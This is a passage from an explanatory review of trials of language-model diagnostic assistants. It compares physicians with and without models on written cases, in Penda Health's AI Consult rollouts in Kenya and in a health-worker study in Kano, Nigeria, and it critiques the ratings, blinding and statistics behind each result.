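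The largest gap between o1-preview and physicians came from five cases about what to do next for a patient, where o1-preview's median score was 89%. The physicians' scores came from an earlier randomized trial of 92 physicians, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. Their median was 34% with ordinary resources and 41% with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. Brodeur and colleagues did not test whether physicians using o1-preview would come close to its 89%.

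### Clinicians with the model

Physicians don't necessarily do as well as the model they consult. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so the model can't have memorized them. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Graders who didn't know which physicians had GPT-4 awarded points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

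The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used GPT-4, so a failure to use it probably doesn't explain the gap. One reason may be that the researchers had refined their own prompt, while the physicians improvised theirs. Only eight of the 50 physicians used a language model at least weekly. GPT-4's own score is also uncertain, because it came from three runs on six cases, and the confidence interval for its lead over unaided physicians ran from 2 to 30 points.

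Later trials have mostly found larger gains. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave the same cases to 70 physicians using a customized GPT-4. The physician and the model each assessed the case, then the model listed their agreements and disagreements and criticized both sets of diagnoses. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the model's assessment first and 82% when they gave their own first.

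The 75% baseline was the second group's score before they saw the model's answers, so their 7-point gain includes any corrections they would have made on a second look alone. Everett and colleagues credit the customized workflow for the improvement over the 2024 trial, but experience with AI could explain part of it. Of their 70 physicians, 27 already used generative AI at least weekly, a much higher share than in 2024, and no group used an ordinary chatbot for comparison.

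*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan that 58 physicians completed after 20 hours of AI training. Those with access to GPT-4o scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those without, and the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Both groups had the training, so the trial measures only the effect of access. The low baseline left far more room for improvement than in the American trials.

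The last column of the table shows each physician group's gain as a percentage of the model's lead over unaided physicians, rounded to the nearest ten percent.

| Trial | Without model | With model | Model alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 10% |
| Trial in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | 70% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 80% |
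| Everett and colleagues, physician first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 60% |

These shares are rough, and the confidence interval in the 2024 trial is compatible with anything from no gain to closing half of the gap. According to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the Pakistani trial, physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases, often because it had missed a warning sign or something about the patient's circumstances. A physician who could tell when to trust the model would therefore score higher than either the model or the physicians did.

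### Certified software that saved time

In September 2026, news outlets reported that certified diagnostic software saved doctors time without making them more accurate. They were describing the ALLIANCE trial, which used written cases and is reported in a preprint by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease* (2026), the researchers randomized 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rare rheumatic conditions with or without Prof. Valmed, a language model sold for medical use in the European Union since 2025. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

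The top diagnosis was correct in 33.3% of cases with the software and 35.0% without it. Physicians averaged 94 seconds per case with the software and 206 seconds without it. Their confidence in their answers averaged 57% with the software, far above their accuracy, and the control group was also overconfident.

Unlike GPT-4 in the 2024 trial, the software on its own was no better than the doctors, ranking the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases. This trial is therefore weak evidence on whether doctors fail to use good advice, because the software gave little of it. The trial also used only three cases, so a different choice of diseases could have changed the result.

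Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that physicians' accuracy rose from 22.2% before they consulted the software to 33.3% afterwards. The control group, who used ordinary search tools, improved from 23.3% to 35.0%. Without a control group, the software would have appeared to cause an 11-point gain that doctors could get by looking things up.

Using a language model does not consistently save time either. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), students with a language model were more accurate than both students without one and the model alone. But students with the model took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for those without it.

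### When the advice is wrong

Average scores don't show what happens when the model is wrong. In the automation-bias trial described earlier, researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice for three of six cases. Physicians who received that advice chose the correct top diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those who received sound advice. The adjusted difference in reasoning scores was 14 points, averaged over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the planted errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three.

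Warnings can recover some of the loss. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light works only if the other models detect the error. They may detect planted errors more easily than those a model makes on its own, because they may make the same errors themselves.

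### Pooled results

Feuerriegel (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that language models improved accuracy by a small amount on average, 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). This would be a gain of about 3 points on the test used by Goh and colleagues, who assumed a standard deviation of about 16 points when they planned their trial.

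*Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026), a meta-analysis of randomized trials, found a similar effect of 0.18 (0.003 to 0.362), but it provides almost no evidence about language models. Its five trials date from 2021 to 2023, and four tested software that reads medical images. Without the trial that had the largest effect, the result was no longer statistically significant. The total of 12,657 participants combines 58 physicians in one trial with thousands of patients in others. The subgroup results are also inconsistent, because four of the trials have a pooled effect of 0.38, and adding one tiny trial should not cut that in half.

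### Stored records of real patients

Stored records come from real patients and are messier than written cases. Brodeur and colleagues ran o1, the full version of o1-preview, on the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and two internal medicine physicians read the same text, and each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The percentages show how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

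| Stage | Text newly available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Nurse's notes and vital signs | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | History, examination, test results and the doctor's reasoning | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | Admitting team's examination, assessment and plan | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the better physician was nine patients at triage and two at admission, where the difference was no longer significant. The graders gave the same score only 54% of the time (kappa 0.51), so a lead of two patients could easily depend on who did the grading. The blinding worked well, though, as one grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%.

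The model did not see the patient, and it read radiologists' reports instead of seeing the scans. The study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), explains that the triage text included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis and that the later text included the treating doctors' reasoning. The comparison with the two physicians was fair because they read the same text, but an assistant that advises the first doctor to see the patient would not have that doctor's conclusions to work from.

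According to the preprint, the team sampled only patients admitted to the hospital. The sample therefore excluded any stroke patient whom doctors misdiagnosed with harmless dizziness and sent home, although an assistant might do the most good for such patients.

The study compared o1 with two internists who read patient files, although The Public's Radio described it as a test against "ER doctors". The researchers did not measure whether o1 would have outperformed the doctors who treated the patients. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told the station that the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

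Medication reviews are a harder test, because the model must both find the problem and propose the right response. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, on coded National Health Service records from north-west England. An experienced clinician checked its output for 277 patients. The model flagged every patient who had a problem with their medicines and correctly cleared 83.1% of those who had none. But it identified all the problems and proposed the right response in only 46.9% of patients.

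Among the mistakes, failures of judgement in context, such as applying a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient, outnumbered factual errors about drugs six to one. Some of these failures may be due to gaps in the data, since the records contained codes but not the free-text notes where a doctor would explain an unusual prescription.

The perfect detection rate may be too high, because the same clinician judged the model's findings and looked for anything it had missed, and someone who has just read a plausible list may stop searching. The team had little alternative, because the right answers were not in the records. Patients' medicines changed within three months after 30.8% of the reviews that doctors had coded as finding a problem, and after 30.2% of those coded as finding none. The sample also included 50 patients chosen because the model had flagged them, so the 83.1%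 would not apply directly to ordinary patients.

### What tests on paper leave out

These studies show that a model can diagnose from a good written account at least as well as many physicians, and that its advice changes what physicians write, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Diagnosing patients in a clinic involves several further difficulties.

A written case contains the facts that its author thought mattered. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, in which researchers cut the history to 20% of the full information. The share of consultations in which models identified the information as insufficient for a decision rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and the models' range of diagnoses did not widen. A clinician who forgets to ask a key question could therefore receive a confident answer based on incomplete information.

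Written cases also nearly always have a diagnosis to find, while about half of the English general practice consultations described earlier involved no new diagnosis. A test made up of these cases can't measure how often an assistant prompts unnecessary investigations in people who would recover anyway.

Physicians in the 2024 trial spent about nine minutes on each case, with no patient present and no others waiting. They had also volunteered for a study of a language model. In Kenya, when clinicians had to click a button to open AI Consult, they did so in fewer than half of their consultations, so an effect measured among volunteers may never reach many patients.

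Scores on written cases cannot show how much harm a revised answer would have prevented or caused, because no patient receives the care that the physician writes down. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before seeing the model's assessment then revised their final diagnosis and next steps. Their scores on those items rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

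## Expert ratings of live visits in Kenya and Nigeria

In a live visit, unlike a written case, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so two recent studies had physicians rate clinicians' decisions made with and without an AI assistant. In Nairobi, the physicians read the clinicians' notes and found clearly fewer errors with the assistant. In Kano, Nigeria, the physicians had examined the same patients themselves and found little or no improvement.

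### Half of Penda's clinicians

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda Health gave the automatic version of AI Consult, with its green, yellow and red alerts, to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Some clinicians left Penda before the rollout began, so Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians with the tool to 49 without it. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, but the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579, which is presumably the right figure.

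For clinicians without the tool, AI Consult ran in *shadow mode*, in which the model read their notes and stored an alert colour and advice that the clinicians didn't see. The team therefore had the tool's output for every visit in both groups. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell by about ten points over the study. On its own, that fall could reflect a change in the season or in the patients. But among clinicians in shadow mode the share stayed between 45% and 50%, so something about having the tool probably caused the fall.

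Shadow mode also gave Penda an early warning that the alerts were having little effect. In the first month, clinicians who saw red alerts left them unresolved nearly as often as colleagues who never saw them. But all these comparisons rely on the tool's own ratings of the notes, and only the clinicians who saw the alerts could learn what would clear them.

To get an independent opinion, the team sent the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits to 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians did not know which group a visit came from or that the study concerned an AI tool. They saw the history, the examination, any test results, the diagnosis and the treatment plan, and rated each of four areas from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

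The tool's colours were related to these ratings in some areas. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last diagnosis alert was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For the choice of tests, the colours had no clear relation to the ratings. Even when the last treatment alert was green, physicians found a treatment error in a third of visits.

### From relative reductions to error rates

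The relative reductions of 16% for diagnostic errors and 13% for treatment errors, together with the numbers needed to treat, give the error rates in each group. Avoiding one diagnostic error per 18.1 visits is a reduction of 5.5 percentage points. If that is 16% of the rate without the tool, the rate without it is 5.5 ÷ 0.16, or about 34.5%, and the rate with it is about 29%. The same calculation for treatment errors gives a fall from about 57% to 49%.

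The table shows this for all four areas in the main period, which began on 1 March. It also gives the relative reduction in the first month, the reduction when a language model rated the notes, and the agreement between pairs of physicians.

| Area | Errors without tool | Errors with tool | Relative reduction | In the first month | Rated by GPT-4.1 | Kappa between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
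| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 16.7% | 46.5% | 0.26 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 13.8% | 9.9% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 6.4% | 19.4% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% | 4.3% | 21.5% | 0.22 |

Half of all visits had a treatment error even with the tool, but the threshold for an error was low. A slightly wrong dose counted, as did a broader-spectrum antibiotic than the infection needed.

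On the scale for tests, physicians gave a 1 or 2 if a useful test was missing, but if the clinician had ordered unjustified tests, the instructions called for a 3, which did not count as an error. A tool that prompted clinicians to test everybody could therefore lower the "error" rate for tests. Physicians also ticked specific faults from a list, and they ticked unjustified tests in 13.9% of visits without the tool and 15.8% with it. That difference is in the opposite direction to the headline result, though it could easily be chance.

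Among the listed faults, the biggest improvements were in what clinicians wrote down. With the tool, notes lacking a relevant part of the physical examination fell from 45% to 34%, and notes lacking key details of the history fell from 69% to 59%. Inappropriate medicines fell from 59% to 52%. The main diagnosis was probably wrong in 26.5% of visits without the tool and 23.2% with it, so the tool avoided about one wrong main diagnosis in every 30 visits. It made no difference to missed additional diagnoses (26.7% without the tool and 27.0% with it) or wrong doses (13.7% and 14.1%).

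### The month without coaching

In February, when clinicians had the tool and some training but nobody was pressing them to use it, the effects on diagnosis and treatment were small, and both confidence intervals included zero. Penda then began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic promoted the tool and coached people individually. Managers told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers.

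Korom and colleagues credit active deployment for the larger effect from March onwards, which is plausible, but other things changed too. During February, Penda's engineers were still rewriting prompts, and they fixed a fault that had made the alerts arrive too late to be useful. A rough calculation from the published intervals also puts the difference between the two periods just short of statistical significance for treatment and well short for diagnosis. For tests, the reduction was larger in the first month.

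If coaching did matter, the study measured the combined effect of the software, the coaching and a ranking, because one group of clinicians had all three and the other had none. Part of the coaching was about documentation, because some clinicians used to write their notes after the patient had left, when it was too late for the tool to help with decisions. A clinic that buys only the software would probably get results closer to February's.

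The median visit also lasted longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes). The extra time was concentrated in visits where the tool ran many times, which suggests that clinicians spent it responding to alerts. Korom and colleagues found fewer treatment errors with the tool even among visits of equal length, so the extra time alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

### How far to trust ratings of notes

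The physicians judged the clinical notes, which AI Consult is partly meant to improve. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. An assistant that makes notes fuller without preventing errors can still appear to prevent them, as in the worked example on reviewers' mistakes.

This could happen at Penda with antibiotics. Physicians using the scale were supposed to give the lowest score to an antibiotic with no indication in the documented findings. A clinician might prescribe one for a sore throat without recording the pus on the patient's tonsils. If an alert prompts the clinician to add that detail, the prescription no longer counts as an error, even though the patient's treatment hasn't changed.

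Some improvements were certainly real. In one visit, a clinician prescribed a steroid combined with a sedating antihistamine for a cold, then replaced it after a red alert. In another, the tool flagged that a two-year-old's blood count indicated anaemia, which the clinician had not diagnosed. But Korom and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the tool, so the examples don't show how much of the average improvement reached patients.

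Two physicians rated each of 1,387 visits, and their agreement on whether there was an error was poor, with kappa ranging from 0.22 to 0.29. For treatment, where about half of visits had an error, this means they agreed on roughly 61% of visits, compared with 50% if they had guessed. As shown earlier, random mistakes by reviewers shrink a measured effect, so the real reduction could be larger. But a bias that all the raters share, such as a better impression of visits with fuller notes, could still distort the result.

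The team also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the notes using the same instructions. Their ratings generally showed larger effects than the physicians' ratings, with treatment errors down by 21.5% and 19.1%. The models agreed with physicians somewhat more than physicians agreed with each other (for treatment, kappa was about 0.34 compared with 0.22), so the models may simply be more consistent raters.

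Korom and colleagues also offer a less favorable explanation, Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Clinicians with AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, could revise their notes until it approved them, and other OpenAI models then graded the result. The larger figure, GPT-4.1's 21.5%, also isn't very stable. It falls to about 13%, in line with the physicians' result, in one of the two statistical models that adjust for clinic and clinician.

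### Missing patients and an interested funder

Penda calls patients eight days after a visit to ask whether they feel better. About 61% of patients in each group did not respond. Among those who did, 3.8% in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better (p = 0.23). Korom and colleagues treat this result as exploratory and rightly point out that the study was too small to detect such a difference. Even if all visits were independent, a study would need about 24,000 respondents per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.8%, and this one had fewer than 8,000.

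The response rates were almost identical in the two groups, so missing patients probably didn't bias the comparison much. But they make it impossible to know how the average patient fared, because people who recover may answer the phone more or less often than people who get worse.

Some outcomes are also hard to interpret. Patients whose prescriptions the physicians rated as inappropriate went elsewhere for further care less often (7.9%) than patients who received only appropriate medicines (12.3%). Presumably many patients want a prescription and are satisfied when they get one. A tool that stops unnecessary antibiotics could therefore lead more patients to go to a pharmacy afterward, which would make the tool look worse on this measure.

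OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and the writing. Of the 18 authors, 17 worked for OpenAI or Penda. These ties seem unlikely to have biased raters who didn't know the study was about AI. They are more likely to have influenced choices such as what counted as an error and which result to headline. The team published its analysis code but kept the patient data private, so outsiders can check the method more easily than the result.

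The case for the study is still a strong one. Penda's allocation of clinicians was random, the raters were blind, and the patients were real. Accounting for the similarity among each clinician's patients barely changed the result: the adjusted reductions were 16.8% for diagnosis (95% confidence interval 7% to 26%) and 12.2% for treatment (5% to 19%). The effect also appeared where it should if the tool worked as intended. In visits with at least one red alert for diagnosis, diagnostic errors fell by 31.5%, about twice the overall reduction. (That comparison is less clean than the main one, because clinicians with the tool learned to avoid red alerts, so the visits that still had one may differ between the groups.)

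These results are good evidence that AI Consult, with coaching, improved what clinicians recorded, as judged by other doctors. They are weaker evidence about how many patients had a wrong diagnosis, because the raters could not question the patients.

### Physicians who saw the patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tried to address this weakness. At two private clinics in Kano, 21 community health workers, who train for three years, saw 660 patients between January and May 2025. At each visit, the health worker questioned and examined the patient, then wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a second version, adopting only the advice they agreed with.

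Neither plan affected the patient's care. A physician saw the same patient straight afterwards, took a new history, and provided the treatment. That evening or the next day, the physician rated both of the health worker's plans without knowing which was which. By then the physician had the results of extra laboratory tests that the researchers arranged.

This before-and-after design is biased in the tool's favour, because health workers knew they would get a second try and may have put less effort into the first plan. This makes a finding of no improvement more convincing.

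Until 25 February, an error in the record system meant that physicians always saw the unassisted plan first, labelled A. Physicians tended to judge whichever plan came first more harshly, so the early ratings would have favoured the assisted plans. The team dropped these ratings, which cut the sample for physicians' ratings from 660 patients to 491, of whom about 450 had complete ratings. It publicly registered this decision when it discovered the error.

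The table gives the main ratings. The intervals come from the published standard errors.

| Rater and measure | Without advice | Change with advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians: any error in the plan | 64.2% | −0.9 points | −4.0 to 2.2 |
| On-site physicians: missing diagnosis | 42.6% | 0.0 points | −1.8 to 1.8 |
| On-site physicians: missing medicine | 38.3% | −2.5 points | −4.9 to −0.1 |
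| On-site physicians: tests of no use, per 100 patients | 8.0 | +2.2 | 0.2 to 4.2 |
| On-site physicians, 59 selected patients: any error | 93.2% | −3.6 points | −13.0 to 5.8 |
| Academic physicians, same 59 patients: any error | 63.4% | −15.8 points | −24.4 to −7.2 |

On-site physicians found an error in almost two-thirds of the plans, which left plenty of room to improve, but the advice barely changed that share. The interval rules out a relative reduction of more than about 6%. Advice slightly reduced the number of missing medicines and instructions but increased the number of useless tests. When physicians compared the original and revised plans directly, they saw no difference in harm for 51% of patients, thought the revised plan less harmful for about 25%, and thought the original less harmful for about 23%.

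One possible benefit was that the share of plans that risked long-term harm, such as disability or death, fell from 8.6% to 7.7%, though chance could explain the drop.

Blinding was imperfect, which is probably unavoidable when one plan includes a language model's suggestions. Physicians who guessed which plan was assisted were right 58% of the time. They also rated a plan more favourably when they believed it was assisted. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the result.

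### The same plans on paper

Abaluck and colleagues also had academic physicians from a teaching hospital in Kano review 59 of the patients, with two reviewers for each. The reviewers never met the patients, but read the health worker's original and revised plans, the on-site physician's note and the test results. They found errors in 63.4% of the original plans and 47.6% of the revised ones, a relative reduction of 25%. The on-site physicians found a reduction of only 4% for the same patients.

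This is the closest thing to a direct test of how much the rating method matters, and it suggests a large effect. But the test was small, and the intervals for the two groups of raters overlap. The researchers also picked these patients because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different, so the result can't be extended to the average visit.

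It is also unclear who was right. When the researchers read through the cases, much of the disagreement seemed to involve patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The advice prompted health workers to do something about it, and the academic reviewers gave them more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. (The researchers' prompt had told the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart problem, yet a sample of its advice opens with a patient's reading of 163/107.)

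The academic reviewers had more training, and a doctor focused on today's complaint may not think about the damage that untreated high blood pressure does years later. But the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have judged that they wouldn't keep taking the tablets. Both explanations fit the data. The two groups' agreement on short-term harm was close to chance, with kappas of 0.03 and 0.06.

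Abaluck and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the harm in the plans, and its ratings showed no significant improvement. This is somewhat reassuring about the Kenyan result, because it suggests that a language model doesn't automatically rate work more favorably when another language model has influenced it.

### What the laboratory found

Laboratory tests remove the need for expert opinion, at least for a few diseases. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them, and then checked which plans would have detected the cases.

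The advice led health workers to order more anaemia and urine tests but hardly changed how many cases they found. Of 49 patients with anaemia, the original plans would have tested four and the revised plans five. Finding that one extra case took 27 more anaemia tests. Another 15 urine tests also found one extra infection. The tests cost about 50 cents each, so the extra tests might still be worth it.

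For malaria, the advice did some good by cutting 30 tests at a time of year when few patients had the disease. One of the 30 would have been positive. In that case, the model's advice was to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug.

The share of patients with the wrong treatment for one of the three conditions stayed at about 7%. Health workers probably overtreat more often in ordinary practice, because in the study they knew researchers were watching and had no patient pressing them for a prescription.

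The anaemia results are also a reason to be cautious about treating the on-site physicians as the standard of truth. The physicians ordered a test for only four of the 49 patients, the same number as the health workers did without help. They saw the results before rating the plans, so this didn't directly distort the ratings. But it means that a plan can become more like the physician's without becoming more correct.

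### Why Nairobi and Kano differ

The studies differed in more than their method of rating. Penda's clinicians were treating their own patients, received advice at several points during the visit, and had managers who cared whether they followed it. The health workers in Kano received one block of advice after finishing a plan that nobody would carry out. They also had less authority in ordinary practice, and said they would have referred 77% of these patients to a physician.

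Penda's first month is a fairer comparison with Kano than its main period, because Kano had no coaching either. In that month, the physicians who read Penda's notes saw only small and uncertain reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors, similar to what the on-site physicians saw in Kano. Coaching and judging visits from notes could each explain some of the gap between the two headline results. The academic reviewers' ratings suggest that judging from notes matters, because the reviewers saw a large improvement in Kano without coaching. Nobody has yet had a second physician sit in on a sample of Penda's visits, which would help separate the two effects.

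Clinicians' own opinions can't settle whether the tools improve care. All 36 Penda clinicians who had the tool and answered an anonymous survey said it improved the quality of their care. In Kano, health workers said the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, but the physicians saw almost no change for the same patients.

### Sorting good advice from bad

An assistant that gives some bad advice can still be safe if clinicians recognise the bad advice and ignore it. There is evidence from both Kenya and Nigeria on whether they do.

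In Kano, the model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, although it was told to write two or three short sentences. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare each suggestion with the on-site physician's plan. If followed, 53% of the suggestions would have moved the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear.

The health workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought them closer to the physician's plan and 34% of those that would have taken them further from it, so they were barely filtering the suggestions. They did best with general advice to patients and worst with laboratory tests, where more than half of the suggestions they followed moved them away from the physician's plan.

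One possible explanation is that the model was given a poor patient history. To test this, the researchers replaced the health worker's record of symptoms and findings with the physician's and ran the model again. Its suggestions on tests improved somewhat, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that departed from the physician's plan. Better questioning by the health worker would therefore have brought the model's suggestions only a little closer to that plan.

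In a review of 1,469 visits at Penda in 2024, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Agweyu and colleagues found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians took up 58% of that advice, while the tool mitigated only about 22% of the risks in their first notes, which points to a worse problem than a lack of filtering.

Most of these adoptions were partial. Clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of the 115 visits (22%), and the advice fully removed a risk in 67 of the 547 visits where the first note contained one (12%). The gap remains on this stricter count but is narrower.

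The most common kind of harmful advice was an unsuitable medicine, in 54 visits, followed by failure to mention a dangerous alternative diagnosis, in 37 visits. Reviewers rated 37 of the 115 cases as major, and one reviewer gave 10 of those ratings.

These results apply to the older version, in which clinicians clicked a button to ask for help. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that clinicians chose one of four prompts and that the safety review covered only the prompt that returns the longest answer. In the later randomized trial of the automatic version, Agweyu and colleagues report that experts rated 4.2% of red-alert advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The two percentages have different denominators because the older one covers all visits in which a clinician asked for help, while the newer one covers only alerts that the model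 classified as urgent.

It is much harder to establish whether any of the harmful advice hurt a patient. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the visits with harmful advice and found no adverse outcome. But a patient who got worse and went to another clinic might not appear in either source. Even if the records were complete and showed no harm among the 67 visits where clinicians took up the advice, the true rate of harm could still be about one in 20.

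## Randomized trials that follow patients

Trials that count deaths, hospital admissions and return visits by patients who are still ill avoid many of the problems with ratings. Doctors can disagree about a note but rarely about whether one of these events happened. The trials need to be large because such events are rare in primary care.

One of the first such trials of a language model took place at Penda Health and used the same AI Consult tool as the earlier rollout.

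### Phoning every patient twice

Agweyu and colleagues ran the trial at all 16 Penda clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it in the same electronic record. A patient's group depended on which officer they saw. Research assistants recruited patients before the consultation, leaving out emergencies, routine visits such as vaccinations, and people they could not phone later. They enrolled 9,691 patients, who did not know which group they were in.

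Research assistants, who also did not know which group each patient was in, phoned patients on days 3 and 14 and called again daily if nobody answered. They lost touch with 90 patients, or about 1%. In the earlier rollout, about 61% of patients did not respond to the follow-up call, so this trial gives a far better picture of how patients fared. The losses were uneven (61 patients with the tool and 29 without it), but too few to change the result much unless a large share of those patients did badly.

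When a patient reported a problem, two physicians from a panel of six Kenyan family doctors independently read a summary that omitted the patient's trial group. They decided whether the problem was a treatment failure and whether it was related to the original complaint. If they still disagreed after discussion, a third physician decided.

The main analysis covers 9,347 patients, or 88% of the 10,591 eligible patients who consented. Of those left out, 570 had an officer who had not agreed to take part, 306 saw officers from both groups, and 254 saw more than one officer from the same group. The methods section describes keeping patients with mixed care in the main analysis, but the flow diagram shows that the researchers removed them. Removing patients after randomization can bias a comparison, for example if sicker patients are more likely to see a second officer. But 130 of the 254 were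 in the group with the tool and 124 in the other, so the bias is probably small.

### What happened to the patients

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), or about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (interval 13 fewer to one more).

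Deaths and hospital admissions were very rare, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.30 to 1.94). That interval is compatible with the tool preventing most such events or nearly doubling them. Independent reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool.

The clinical notes improved clearly. The physician panel rated 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for completeness. However, officers could copy parts of the model's suggestions into the note, so the panel was sometimes rating text the model had written.

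The researchers also checked specific decisions in the records, which depend less on how well a note reads.

| Decision | Without tool | With tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 46% | 42% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure in adults | 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 23.5% | 17.4% | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
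| Malaria drug given without a positive test | 24% | 20% | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in children under five | 36% | 38% | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |

None of these comparisons shows a clear improvement. Most of the groups were small (only 59 patients received a malaria drug, for example), so the trial could have missed an improvement in some of these decisions. But the blood pressure comparison includes more than 5,500 adults, and its result was, if anything, worse with the tool. A large improvement in treatment plans therefore seems unlikely, unless it was in conditions that the researchers did not check separately.

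Two smaller findings favour the tool. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient after adjustment, while the model cost about 4 cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the main results, and they suggest that officers may have picked cheaper antibiotics. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, whereas visits in the earlier rollout took three minutes longer with the tool.

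### How the raw rates and the adjusted ratio can disagree

Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool, but the adjusted ratio favours the tool. Both results can be correct if the officers with the tool saw more of their patients at clinics where treatment fails more often.

At some clinics, patients were split unevenly between the two groups. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it. In the earlier rollout, Penda had assigned half of the officers within each clinic to the tool because the clinics serve different populations, as Korom and colleagues explain. The trial's researchers randomized officers in blocks of four to eight and do not describe balancing the groups within clinics.

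The article doesn't list failures by clinic, but the totals show how much clinics would need to differ. The table divides the clinics into the eight where more patients saw an officer with the tool and the eight where fewer did. It uses the real patient numbers and invented failure counts, chosen so that they add up to the trial's totals and the tool reduces the failure rate by about a quarter in both groups.

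| Clinics | Patients without tool | Failures | Patients with tool | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with more tool patients | 1,511 | 52 (3.4%) | 3,291 | 88 (2.7%) |
| Eight with fewer tool patients | 3,143 | 42 (1.3%) | 1,402 | 14 (1.0%) |
| All | 4,654 | 94 (2.0%) | 4,693 | 102 (2.2%) |

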